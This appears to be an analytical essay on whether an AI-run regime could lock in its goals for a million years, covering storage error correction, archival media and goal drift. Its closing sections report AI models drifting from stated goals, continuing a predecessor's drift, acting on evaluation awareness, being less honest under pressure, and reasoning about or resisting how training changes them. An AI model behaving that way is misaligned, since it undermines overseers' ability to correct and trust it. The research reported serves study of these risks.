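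There are two explanations for this, and both bear on whether an AI regime would do better. The first is that complicated things wear out. *Demographics of co-ageing complex systems* explains that a jet engine or a human body becomes more likely to fail as it ages, whereas a radioactive nucleus has the same chance of decaying at any age. One theory it describes is that in a network of interdependent parts, each breakdown damages others. The second explanation, which Ciliberti favours for empires, is competition. An empire improves its defences, but its rivals improve too, so it gains nothing on them. A regime that ruled the whole world would not face this competition, but it would still wear out unless it could keep replacing its parts with fresh copies.

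### When we don't know the rate

Nobody knows what failure rate an AI regime would have, so to estimate its chance of lasting a million years, we should work out the chance under each possible rate and average the results, weighted by how likely each rate is. Suppose we are 90% confident that the regime would fail at the rate of an ordinary empire and 10% confident that it would have a near-zero rate, say 1 in 100 million a year. The chance of survival is practically zero in the first case and 99% in the second, so the overall chance is 9.9%. Averaging the rates instead would give about 0.3% a year, which would wrongly imply that survival for a million years is practically impossible.

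A forecast over a million years therefore depends almost entirely on how likely we think the near-zero rate is. Whether the alternative is 5% or 0.3% a year makes almost no difference, because at either rate the regime would almost certainly fail within that time. So even extensive evidence that past regimes were fragile can't bring the probability of survival close to zero unless we are also convinced that AI regimes would resemble past ones. The 10% here is only an illustration, and someone who thinks a near-zero rate is impossible should replace it with zero.

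Some regimes may already have been more stable than others. If all 168 of Ciliberti's empires had faced the same constant failure rate, with a mean lifetime of 298 years, the expected number reaching 2,000 years would be only about 0.2. Two of them, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, lasted about that long. These two may have had lower failure rates than the rest, or the database may combine several states that other historians would separate, but two cases are too few to tell.

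A track record is more useful than the rule of three suggests if we consider only two possible failure rates, an ordinary empire's and the near-zero rate. If we start with 10% credence in the near-zero rate and the regime then lasts a thousand years, our credence should rise to about 76%, because an ordinary empire would have had only about a 3.5% chance of lasting so long. But a thousand years of survival would barely help us distinguish the near-zero rate from a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. A regime with that risk would have a 99% chance of surviving its first thousand years, but it would almost certainly not survive a million.

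### Do societies eventually fall into a stable state?

Finnveden and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions.

First, the yearly chance of entering a stable state must not fall too fast. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves every century, the society has only about an 18% chance of ever entering one. Awkwardly, the argument about stable states requires that a free society can't keep reducing its chance of being captured, while lock-in escape velocity requires that a regime can keep reducing its chance of falling.

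Second, the stable state must be impossible, or almost impossible, to leave. Suppose a world has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering a tyranny, and its tyrannies fall at the rate of ordinary empires. In the long run, it will spend about 23% of its time under tyranny, in many separate episodes. If its tyrannies instead have a 1 in 10 million chance of falling each year, it will spend more than 99.9% of its time under tyranny. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that very stable regimes are possible, so it can't be used to show that they are.

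Third, nothing else must happen first. Human extinction is also a state with no way out. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, note that if Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century applied to every century, the risk over a thousand years would reach 84%. They use the figure to show what is at stake, and argue that the risk will fall. If it stayed constant, and the chance of entering a stable regime were one in a thousand each year, the regime would come first only about 35% of the time. A different stable regime could also come first. If a lasting free constitution is nine times as likely to arise each year as a lasting tyranny, and either would prevent the other, the tyranny comes first in one case out of ten.

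Which political arrangements are stable then matters more than whether the world ends up in a stable one. Jebari and Adler review scholars of international relations who have argued about this for reasons unrelated to AI. Alexander Wendt thinks that a world state is inevitable, probably within about 200 years, and that it can be stable only if it recognises all its citizens as equals. People denied recognition will struggle for it, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. Their rulers also gain little satisfaction, because they value recognition less when it comes from people they regard as inferior. Daniel Deudney expects a system in which states jointly restrain one another's most destructive weapons without merging into a single state. John Mearsheimer denies that any state can dominate the globe, because oceans make it too hard to conquer and hold distant regions. Jebari and Adler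 answer that long-range military technology has been weakening that barrier for two centuries.

If Wendt is right, a world tyranny is a stage on the way to something better. But his mechanism depends on subjects who want recognition and rulers who find it hard to refuse them. With cheap AI enforcers, the rulers could easily refuse, and in MacAskill's example of a population designed to approve of its dictator, nobody would demand recognition.

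## Can a regime's goals be stored unchanged for a million years?

The argument's first premise is that a regime can keep an exact record of its goals for as long as it needs one. The symbols must stay intact, someone must be able to read them, and readers must understand them as the founders did. Each of these can fail without the others. Egyptian hieroglyphs survived on temple walls for about 1,400 years while nobody could read them. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and judges can all read the words but still disagree about which punishments they cover.

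Keeping the symbols that record a regime's goals intact and readable is mostly an engineering problem, with a known solution if someone maintains the equipment. Preserving what the symbols mean is harder. A regime could store a mind that knew what the founders wanted, but this would work only if the mind stayed loyal to them.

### Letting copies outvote errors

Computers store data as bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. Heat, worn parts and cosmic rays occasionally flip one. The simplest remedy is to keep three copies of every bit and regularly reset all three to the majority value. An error then becomes permanent only if two copies flip between resets. If each copy has a small chance q of flipping in that time, the chance of a wrong majority is about 3q². With five copies, three must flip, and the chance is about 10q³, which is far smaller because q is tiny.

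A reader asked Finnveden, the lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. In his calculation, he assumed one vote a day and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. The flip rate comes from a programmers' question-and-answer site and describes ordinary working memory. He thinks storage built for stability would do much better. The table gives his results, along with the same calculation for a gigabyte over a million years.

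| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a petabyte after a billion years | Expected errors in a gigabyte after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about half of all bits | 44 million |
| 3 | 2 million | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | practically none |

A petabyte stored in five copies has about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error, and a gigabyte stored in three copies has about a 99.8% chance of surviving a million years without one.

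Voting doesn't help if an earthquake wrecks the whole machine, so Finnveden also spread the data over five sites. He gave each site a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, which he thinks is too pessimistic, and assumed that the regime would replace the loss within a day. The chance that all five sites lose their data on the same day at some point in a billion years is then about 0.04%. Storing five copies of one petabyte at each site takes 25 petabytes. Over a million years, four sites give the same 0.04% chance, so storing the gigabyte takes only 12 gigabytes in all.

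A gigabyte would hold a constitution as long as a couple of hundred Bibles. An AI system with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need two terabytes (2,000 gigabytes). Keeping three copies of each bit would leave about four errors in the system after a million years, while keeping five would reduce the chance of any error to about one in five billion.

### Doing better than plain copies

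An error-correcting code takes less space than storing full copies. It adds a few check bits to each block of data, chosen so that any two valid blocks differ in several places. A slightly damaged block is then still closer to the original than to any other valid block, so a computer can work out what the original was. For example, the Hamming code adds three check bits to four bits of data and can repair any single error among the seven, while three copies of the same four bits would take up twelve.

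According to Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, if a medium flips a random fraction p of its bits, at most 1 − H(p) of its capacity can reliably hold useful data, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Below that limit, engineers can make the chance of failure as small as they like by coding the data in longer blocks, without using a larger share of the space for redundancy. *High-fidelity six-dimensional optical data storage* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical disc that gets 0.55% of its bits wrong. The formula gives a limit of 95% for that error rate, which matches the paper's projection that about 0.38 petabits of the disc's theoretical 0.4 petabits would be usable.

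By coincidence, 0.55% is also the share of bits that would flip in a million years at Finnveden's rate if nobody held any votes. So in principle, about 5% extra storage would be enough to recover the whole file after a million years without maintenance, provided the only hardware errors were random bit flips. After a billion years, about half the bits would be wrong, which is no better than random, so the file could not be recovered without repairs along the way.

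Errors can also build up when an AI system runs a long calculation. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes the same remedy, which is to split the calculation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common answer. The hardware per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps to keep the overall error rate constant. Going from a billion steps to a billion billion therefore only doubles the hardware needed for each step.

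All these methods need discrete symbols. A machine can restore a 1 that has drifted to 0.9 because only 0 and 1 are allowed. If 0.9 were also a permitted value, the machine couldn't detect the error. Almost all of today's AI systems run on discrete numbers, so this requirement is not much of an obstacle.

### Errors that strike several copies at once

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and its result is extremely sensitive to that assumption. If one flip in a million also flipped a second copy of the same bit, the expected number of errors in the gigabyte would rise from 0.002 to about 130.

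Real hardware errors do cluster. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the kind of graphics processor that runs AI in data centres. Among the errors that flipped bits, fewer than 40% changed only one bit, and the damaged addresses tended to recur at regular intervals. The researchers studied permanent faults in a chip's circuits, so their results don't give an error rate for stored data, but they suggest that a regime shouldn't run all three of its voters on one chip.

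The votes must also be frequent. If they took place once a year instead of once a day, the gigabyte's chance of lasting a million years without error would drop from 99.8% to about 49%.

David Rosenthal, a sceptic who worked on digital preservation at Stanford's libraries, measures storage by its "bit half-life", the time after which a bit has an even chance of having flipped (*Bit Preservation*, 2010). To have an even chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a century, storage would need a bit half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. No affordable experiment could confirm such a half-life.

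Measured error rates are not encouraging. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, wrote 97 petabytes to its own data stores over six months and checked them. About one byte in a billion had gone permanently bad without any reported error, which implies a half-life of at most about 200 million years. Finnveden's example assumes a half-life of about 130 million years for unprotected memory, so CERN's stores kept bits only about as well, even though most of them already spread redundant data across several disks.

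Rosenthal attributes such results to what the simple models leave out, including software bugs, correlated disk failures and people. Operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years.

This problem is less serious for the argument than it seems. By Rosenthal's measure, keeping a gigabyte for a million years is a hundred times easier than keeping a petabyte for a century, because the file is a million times smaller and the time only ten thousand times longer. He calls bit preservation "fundamentally a question of budgets", and while the libraries he discusses can't afford many copies of a petabyte, a state could easily afford thousands of copies of a gigabyte.

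Still, as with the regime's five sites in the previous section, extra copies don't help against a cause that reaches all of them. Voting can even make sabotage worse, because if someone secretly altered three of the five sites, the system would overwrite the other two to match.

The usual defence is to store the copies in ways that are as different as possible. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, an earlier paper that Rosenthal co-wrote, recommends independent copies, frequent checks for hidden damage, and fast automatic repair. Rosenthal also backs up his own mail server on write-once discs, which an intruder could destroy but not edit. A regime would have good reason to store its constitution the same way. Encrypting it would be riskier because, as Rosenthal pointed out in a talk, *Archival Storage* (2025), losing the key means losing the whole archive.

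### What has lasted so far

People can make a record last either by storing it in something durable or by copying it repeatedly.

Glass is the leading candidate for storing data without maintenance. In Microsoft's Project Silica, lasers write tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a glass plate. In *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, Allison, Anderson and colleagues report fitting 4.8 terabytes into a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick, enough for two copies of the trillion-parameter AI system. According to *Laser-written glass plates could store data for thousands of years* (Dumé, 2026), the team repeatedly heated written glass to 500 °C and inferred that the data would last 10,000 years at 290 °C. That estimate ignores mechanical stress and chemical corrosion.

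The University of Southampton says in *Storing humanity's legacy* (2025) that its "5D" glass crystals can hold 360 terabytes for billions of years. TechRadar's *Groundbreaking "5D memory crystal" storage* gives a lifetime of 13.8 billion years for a disc of this kind from the company SPhotonix. The prototypes write 4 megabytes a second, so a gigabyte would take about four minutes and a full disc nearly three years.

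Estimates that data could last a million or a billion years come from theory and short tests. *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard reasoning. A bit is lost when random heat pushes the material over an energy barrier, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. By the paper's formula, data will last a million years if the barrier is 63 times the typical thermal energy, and a billion years if it is 70 times. A barrier only 11% higher thus makes the data last a thousand times longer. But if the barrier were 10% lower than the engineers thought, data expected to last a million years would last only about 1,800.

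Researchers sealed tungsten lines in silicon nitride and heated the sample to 200 °C for an hour. They saw no damage, and by their model the test was more than enough to show that the sample would last a million years. A second sample, with square barcodes, cracked at higher temperatures, and their software could no longer read some of the codes. Four hours at 1,100 °C, a temperature a house fire can reach in places, completely destroyed the tungsten lines. The researchers note that heating tests can't measure the risk of theft or a meteor strike.

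DNA is the only information store with a track record over such periods. Killgrove (2026), in *Scientists show that DNA can last for up to 50,000 years*, reports that researchers extracted it from animals that died in South Africa during the last ice age, even though heat speeds its decay. Researchers have also recovered DNA about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland, but only in short fragments. Sealing DNA in silica protects it. *Adaptive Sampling for Storage of Progressive Images on DNA* (2026) cites an experiment in which DNA sealed this way remained readable after artificial ageing equivalent to 2,000 years in central Europe.

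Living things have kept some DNA sequences unchanged for much longer than a million years by copying them. *Algorithms for locating extremely conserved elements in multiple sequence alignments* describes 481 stretches of DNA, each at least 200 letters long, that are identical in humans, mice and rats. The ancestors of rodents and primates diverged about 80 million years ago, according to Gross (2007) in *Are "Ultraconserved" Genetic Elements Really Indispensable?*. Natural selection presumably removes animals in which these stretches change. Yet most known mutations in such regions have no obvious effect, and *Non-Random Association of Ultraconserved Genomic Elements (UCE) with Human Genes* calls the reason these regions have survived unresolved.

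These stretches are a weaker precedent than they look, because geneticists found them by searching for whatever had not changed. They make up a tiny part of a genome of three billion letters. A regime has to preserve a message it chose in advance.

Copies can match one another even after they have all changed from the original. This has happened to the genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. They are the most conserved genes in all of life, according to *Rates of gene conversions between Escherichia coli ribosomal operons*, and the several copies within one genome are nearly identical. But Parks, Kurylo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implications of sequence variation on the evolution of rRNA* that the genes differ between species, so the copies within a genome have changed together. A regime that only compared copies of its goals with one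 another could miss a change that all of them shared. It would also need a fixed reference, such as a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the original file. Repeating the calculation on an altered file would almost always give a different number.

Scribes and reciters had their own ways of catching errors. The Great Isaiah Scroll from the Dead Sea caves is about a thousand years older than the oldest complete Hebrew Bibles, and it has much the same text, with many differences in spelling and some in wording. But some fragments of Jeremiah from the caves follow a noticeably shorter version of the book. Indian priests have memorised the Vedas for around 3,000 years, partly by reciting the words in several interlocking orders, which works rather like an error-correcting code.

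| Record | Time | Errors | Left alone or copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraconserved DNA | 80 million years | none, but chosen for that reason | copied |
| DNA in Greenland's frozen ground | 2 million years | broken into short pieces | left alone |
| The Vedas | about 3,000 years | unknown, as no early written copy survives | copied from memory |
| Hebrew text of Isaiah | about 1,000 years | many in spelling, some in wording | copied by hand |
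| Tungsten disc | over 1 million years, predicted | none visible after one hour at 200 °C | left alone |
| Project Silica glass | over 10,000 years, predicted | not yet tested by time | left alone |
| Southampton's 5D glass | billions of years, predicted | not yet tested by time | left alone |

No one has yet kept a chosen message free of error for even 100,000 years. But digital codes did not exist before the twentieth century, and a regime could combine the two methods by checking its working copies against a master copy stored in glass.

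### Finding someone who can read it

The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, has lasted 900 years, while its digital counterpart lasted only twenty, according to the Long Now Foundation's *One Billion Years of Memory*. Anyone who knows the language and the handwriting can read the book, but a disc can't be read without a working player.

Newer media are harder to read. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026) describes glass storage that is read with a microscope and decoded by a machine-learning system. If the only copy of the decoder were stored in the glass, nobody could retrieve it. De Vries and colleagues propose putting the simplest information in marks large enough to see by eye or with an ordinary microscope, and including plans for a machine that could read the rest.

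Planners at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste site in New Mexico, have to warn people up to 10,000 years from now, who may speak no language we know. They have considered pictures, messages in several languages and menacing earthworks, but no one will know for millennia whether these work. Future readers must also be able to reach the record. Microsoft put much of the world's open-source software on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard so that it would survive an apocalypse. *Archival Storage* makes fun of the plan because the survivors would have to cross almost 600 miles of stormy sea to fetch the film.

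A regime that never stops running can preserve a record much more easily than a time capsule can. It can move the record to each new format while the old machines still work, then convert it back to check that nothing has changed. Rosenthal warns against assuming that such moves are free of error. A regime that moved the record every ten years would do so 100,000 times in a million years. If each move had a one-in-a-million chance of an unnoticed mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. The regime could reduce that risk by going back to the glass master or by keeping the same format.

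### Why store a mind?

A perfectly preserved text still covers only the questions its authors thought of. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the Bible, whose authors have influenced today's world far more than people who lived before writing. But nobody can work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they recorded too little of their views.

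A stored mind can hold much more than a written text. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, a regime could store copies of its founders and consult them. Otherwise it could build an AI system that spent a long time talking to the founders about difficult cases, and keep that system along with a mass of data about them. Suppose the founders banned weapons of mass destruction, and 900,000 years later engineers want to build a device that could push an asteroid away from the Earth or towards it. The text of the ban may not help the regime decide whether to allow the device. The stored mind could at least give an opinion, and the regime could start up several fresh copies, brief each one differently, and see whether they agreed.

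But error correction also preserves mistakes. If the AI system misunderstood what the founders wanted when they stored it, every copy will misunderstand them in the same way for a million years. A trillion parameters are also harder to inspect than a page of law. And before the system can judge the asteroid device, it must learn about a world its makers never saw, which might change its goals.

The reader who had asked Finnveden for the storage calculation also wondered whether a civilisation that used 24 of every 25 units of storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. The reader added that even a government with no rivals might accept some risk of its values changing in return for ten times the usable space. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit a civilisation handled would be a serious handicap, but thought that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of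 its main decision-makers, would take few resources. He also suspected that unchecked errors would often split a society into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, so even rulers who cared nothing for their founders' values would want to prevent them. He expected a government without rivals to have so many resources that it would usually be glad to give up the space, though one that cared little about the distant future might not bother.

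## Would AI systems keep pursuing the stored goals?

A regime can store its goals perfectly and still end up pursuing different ones. Error correction keeps stored bits intact and makes programs run as written, but a program that learns changes as it runs. An AI system that helps to govern a country has to learn new facts and adapt to new problems. Any of those changes could also shift its goals, even if the hardware works without error, just as soldiers can decide to desert after reading a pamphlet.

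*AGI and Lock-in* lists what usually changes people's goals: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. The paper suggests an evolutionary explanation for these changes. People want things such as food and status, which tended to help their ancestors have more descendants, rather than aiming to have as many descendants as possible. Which of these things helped most depended on a person's age and circumstances. Developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could leave out most of these causes of change, but not new information, which the system needs to do its job.

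### Where are the goals kept?

The risk that new information will change a system's goals depends on the system's design. A system might keep its goal in a separate module, such as a formula that scores possible outcomes, while the rest of the system learns how to get high scores without changing the formula. One reader asked Finnveden whether goals would be stable by default in such a system. He agreed that the regime would only need to store the file containing the values with enough redundancy, and that most of the paper's discussion of goal stability would then be irrelevant.

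He had mostly been imagining a system whose goals are spread throughout it, as they seem to be in people. Human values look like a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and patterns of thought, and nobody can isolate them from the parts of the mind that learn. If AGI is similar, it is hard to be confident that new experiences would never change its goals.

A separate module may be less safe than Finnveden's answer implies. A formula refers to things in the world, and the system's understanding of the world is in the part that learns. For example, a formula might reward obedience to the law by all citizens. If the system's idea of a citizen changes, the same formula applies to different people. The paper describes this as an especially difficult case. So even if a separate module kept the wording of a goal fixed, the regime would still have to prevent changes in how the system interprets it.

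Today's language models have features of both designs. Training gives them dispositions spread across billions of weights. Whoever deploys a model can also write a goal in its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model can refer to while it works.

### An easier version of the alignment problem

Getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, and that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling one another. But they think people could probably solve it with enough time and effort, and that a regime would need to solve only an easier version.

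The regime would need only human-level AI, since people already run states. If it were already dominant, it could also ban rival systems and take as long as it liked to examine each new one of its own, whereas a company that spent ten years on each would lose to its competitors. The AI's goals wouldn't have to match the regime's perfectly, because the founders' alternative is to rely on their descendants, and each generation's values will differ somewhat from the last one's.

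The paper also considers filling the government with digital copies of human brains, which would carry over their owners' goals in detail. But people want things for themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. In the government of Stalins that MacAskill imagined in his essay for Forethought, for example, each Stalin might want to be in charge. Human minds also drift in ways that a designed system might not.

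If even the easier problem proves too hard, or nobody solves it in time, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than human politics is to carry on as before. They don't discuss whether those systems could form a stable regime of their own.

The philosopher Michael Plant pointed out an apparent tension. The argument concerns what people could do with aligned AI, while many who fear an AI catastrophe say that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that these pessimists mostly agree that alignment is possible in principle. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who wrote that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, the disagreement is about whether anyone will have enough time to solve alignment.

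The regime would have time to build AI systems carefully only after it became dominant, and it might have become dominant by using systems it built in a hurry. Those earlier systems would probably help to design and test their replacements. If they were subtly disloyal, the regime couldn't trust that work, so it would need a way to check them that didn't depend on their own reports.

### One dilemma from start to finish

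Even well-aligned systems might drift occasionally, so Finnveden and colleagues propose safeguards for the institution as a whole. In general, they would limit the power of systems that have been learning and acting for a long time and give as much control as possible to systems that have barely changed.

Suppose a regime's founders wanted all laws to pass by popular vote, with one vote for each citizen. Three hundred thousand years later, surgeons learn to link human brains, and groups of a thousand people begin to share memories and make decisions as one. The founders never considered whether a linked group should have a thousand votes or one.

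If the AI official that keeps the electoral roll meets a case its instructions don't cover, it asks a central body of interpreters, because it was built to do whatever they would want. The paper favours this arrangement when a regime's goals are complicated, because it is simpler for supervisors to check whether an official can predict the interpreters' rulings and is trying to follow them. If every official had its own understanding of democracy, officials in different provinces might start counting votes differently and come into conflict. But a single fault in a central body could corrupt everything. The regime could reduce that danger by having several bodies of interpreters settle their differences before any ruling took effect.

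To get a ruling, the regime starts up the original AI system exactly as the founders left it. This system has had no chance to drift, but it has no information about linked brains, and learning about them might change it. The regime therefore starts many copies and briefs them in different orders. Some are told about the surgery first, others are given the case for a thousand votes first, and others the case for one. A few copies advise on what to tell the rest. The copies then compare their conclusions and discuss any disagreements. As with the dictator's constitution, verdicts that depend on the order of the briefing would point to drift or to a gap in the founders' wishes.

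Next, copies that know less check the copies that know more. Suppose that after months of study, the judges favour giving a group of a thousand people a single vote, because its members no longer make up their own minds. A copy that hasn't done this study hears a short, honest summary of their reasoning. If it is confident that the founders would never have accepted the change, it raises the alarm. However, it might object only because it knows less. A regime that always sided with the less informed copy would avoid some drift, but it would also reject some correct conclusions.

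Once there is a ruling, other systems carry it out. The regime tests them in simulated elections, has several of them do the same count, and accepts the majority result. After each election it resets them to a state it has already tested. Some jobs, such as designing a voting machine for linked brains, need long experience and don't allow resets this frequent. For these, the paper suggests finding the smallest change that would give a trusted system the necessary skill, then having copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve every new design.

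If the judges can't agree, a cautious regime could choose a poor but not disastrous option, such as leaving everyone's vote alone and banning new links. It could also build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome question and keep it away from all the other systems. A contradictory set of values might last indefinitely if nobody was allowed to examine it, so at the extreme the regime could forbid philosophy altogether, or halt technology so that fewer new dilemmas arose.

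The paper concedes that institutions that keep examining their values might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. In that case, only a regime that refused to examine its values could lock in any values it liked. Some of the safeguards involve repeatedly restarting and testing AI systems, which would raise serious ethical problems if those systems could be harmed. These problems might keep a decent government from using the safeguards, but they wouldn't stop an unscrupulous one.

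Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They point out that human institutions can be quite stable even though their staff have their own goals. But the empires described earlier lasted about 300 years on average, so the safeguards would have to make an enormous difference.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

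Voting corrects random errors of judgement just as well as random errors in storage. Suppose 21 copies vote on each dilemma, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that a majority, at least 11, are wrong is about 1 in 740,000. If a serious dilemma came up once a century, the regime would face 10,000 of them in a million years, and the chance of even one wrong ruling would be about 1.3%.

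Now suppose that one dilemma in a thousand involves an argument that misleads every copy. The regime should expect about ten wrong rulings in a million years, and adding more copies wouldn't reduce that number. To have a 90% chance of making no wrong rulings in that time, it would need to cut the rate of such arguments to about one in 95,000 dilemmas.

Copies of one system are especially likely to share mistakes because they have the same design and training, even if different briefings give them different experiences. Resetting them wouldn't solve this. A reset removes whatever a system has learned since the regime stored it, but it also restores any flaw the system had at the time, so an argument that misled a fresh copy once could mislead later copies too. The founders could store several judges with different designs, which might not all fall for the same argument, but they would have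 to be sure that each one understood their wishes.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the foundations of reasoning, raised this objection in the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* in October 2022. He imagined a civilisation that had locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the flaw in reasoning that makes it persuasive is widespread in the civilisation. The civilisation therefore adopts the new design and fills its territory with something other than what it intended.

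Dai didn't think the civilisation could solve this by locking in one specific design. That design might be poor, and another mistaken argument could still mislead the civilisation about how to produce as much of it as possible.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He said that a civilisation which keeps thinking about its values can't be certain it is thinking correctly, although it can repeat the process under different conditions and have many people and AI systems review the arguments. The paper's claim was only that such a civilisation could remove the other sources of instability. His best guess was that a competent, open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would probably reach correct answers where they exist. He was more pessimistic about one strongly attached to its current views, and most of the regimes that worry writers on this subject would be like that.

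Dai also doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch every argument that exploited such a flaw. Finnveden answered that a regime could be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology, and letting none do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai questioned whether technology and philosophy are so separate, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. The surgeons' discovery of brain-linking, for example, immediately raises the question of what counts as one voter.

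Riedel said that the paper was mostly about feasibility. Dai replied that the losses from lock-in may matter more, for example if the only feasible method would waste 99% of the universe's potential value. But he granted that lock-in is clearly feasible for anyone willing to accept extreme losses.

A tyrant who mainly wants to stay in power might accept both a ban on philosophy and a mistaken ruling about who counts as a foreigner. He would lose little from the ban, and the mistake would leave the same AI in charge. Dai's objection therefore weakens the claim that a regime could preserve complex values more than the claim that it could keep everyone else out of power.

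### How well do current models keep their goals?

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage the investments of a fictional firm. The system prompt told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers then pushed each model towards the other goal with news of successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied staff and stakeholders. None of these directly told the model to change its goal.

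Each run lasted 30 simulated quarters, and the researchers used 20 random starting points. They compared how much of its budget each model put into stocks that suited its goal, with and without the pressure. The pressure reduced this share by 51 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, and by 25 to 37 points when the goal was low emissions. More emphatic prompts made the models drift much less. The best performer, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but all four models drifted to some degree.

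In a study by Arike and colleagues, models drifted from their goal even though they had its correct wording the whole time. This is a small-scale example of drift despite perfect storage. The researchers found evidence that models became more inclined to copy patterns in the preceding text as that text grew longer.

Newer models do much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with an emphatic prompt and the goal of profit. The older GPT-4o mini still drifted, but newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. This is rapid progress, but it is far from showing the reliability a million-year regime would need. Ten runs of 30 steps give each model 300 chances to drift. By the rule of three, a model that never drifts in that many steps might still have a drift rate of up to 1% per step.

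Much of this resistance disappeared when a model took over from one that had already drifted. The researchers let GPT-4o mini trade for 30 steps, then gave the record of its decisions to a newer model, which traded for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to maximising profits.

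This result supports frequent resets but also shows a limit to them. A regime that replaces a drifted official with a fresh copy gains little if the copy picks up the drift from its predecessor's files. The regime can't withhold all the files, because the copy has to learn what has happened since the founding.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Their behaviour was stable, but it followed their own past actions instead of the written goal. A regime with a stored constitution would want AI systems to follow the written goal even when it conflicts with their past actions.

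Goals instilled by training may be more durable than written instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that, in tests, three models writing software readily broke instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations tended to become more common as the task went on. Founders who wanted their goals to last would therefore have reason to train them into an AI system instead of just writing them down. But goals produced by training are spread through the whole system and hard to inspect, and the system might ignore a written constitution that conflicted with them.

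Supervising a system as it works could catch some drift before it does much harm. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to detect and correct in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. Checking only at the end may reveal the drift after the agent has done a lot of work. The paper proposes training a second AI system to notice and correct drift as the agent works, which resembles the supervision in *AGI and Lock-in*.

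OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Finnveden and colleagues anticipated this problem and argue that testers at least as capable as the system would notice anything that gave a test away. They add that tools for reading a system's internal workings could provide a separate check. Their answer fits a regime that has stopped improving its AI better than it fits today's developers, who keep building more capable models.

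In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the misaligned actions it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and served the user's task, not an independent goal. By the standard of *AGI and Lock-in*, such actions look more like mistakes than sabotage. Still, at a rate of one in 10,000, a state whose AI officials took a billion actions a day would have 100,000 misaligned actions among them. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Desirable traits can evidently weaken between versions, so a regime that kept upgrading its AI would have to check each new one.

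Recent evidence also suggests that some models consider how training might change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) draws on transcripts from standard tests, which the researchers read at the safety lab Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action, making similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn rewards. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce and sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

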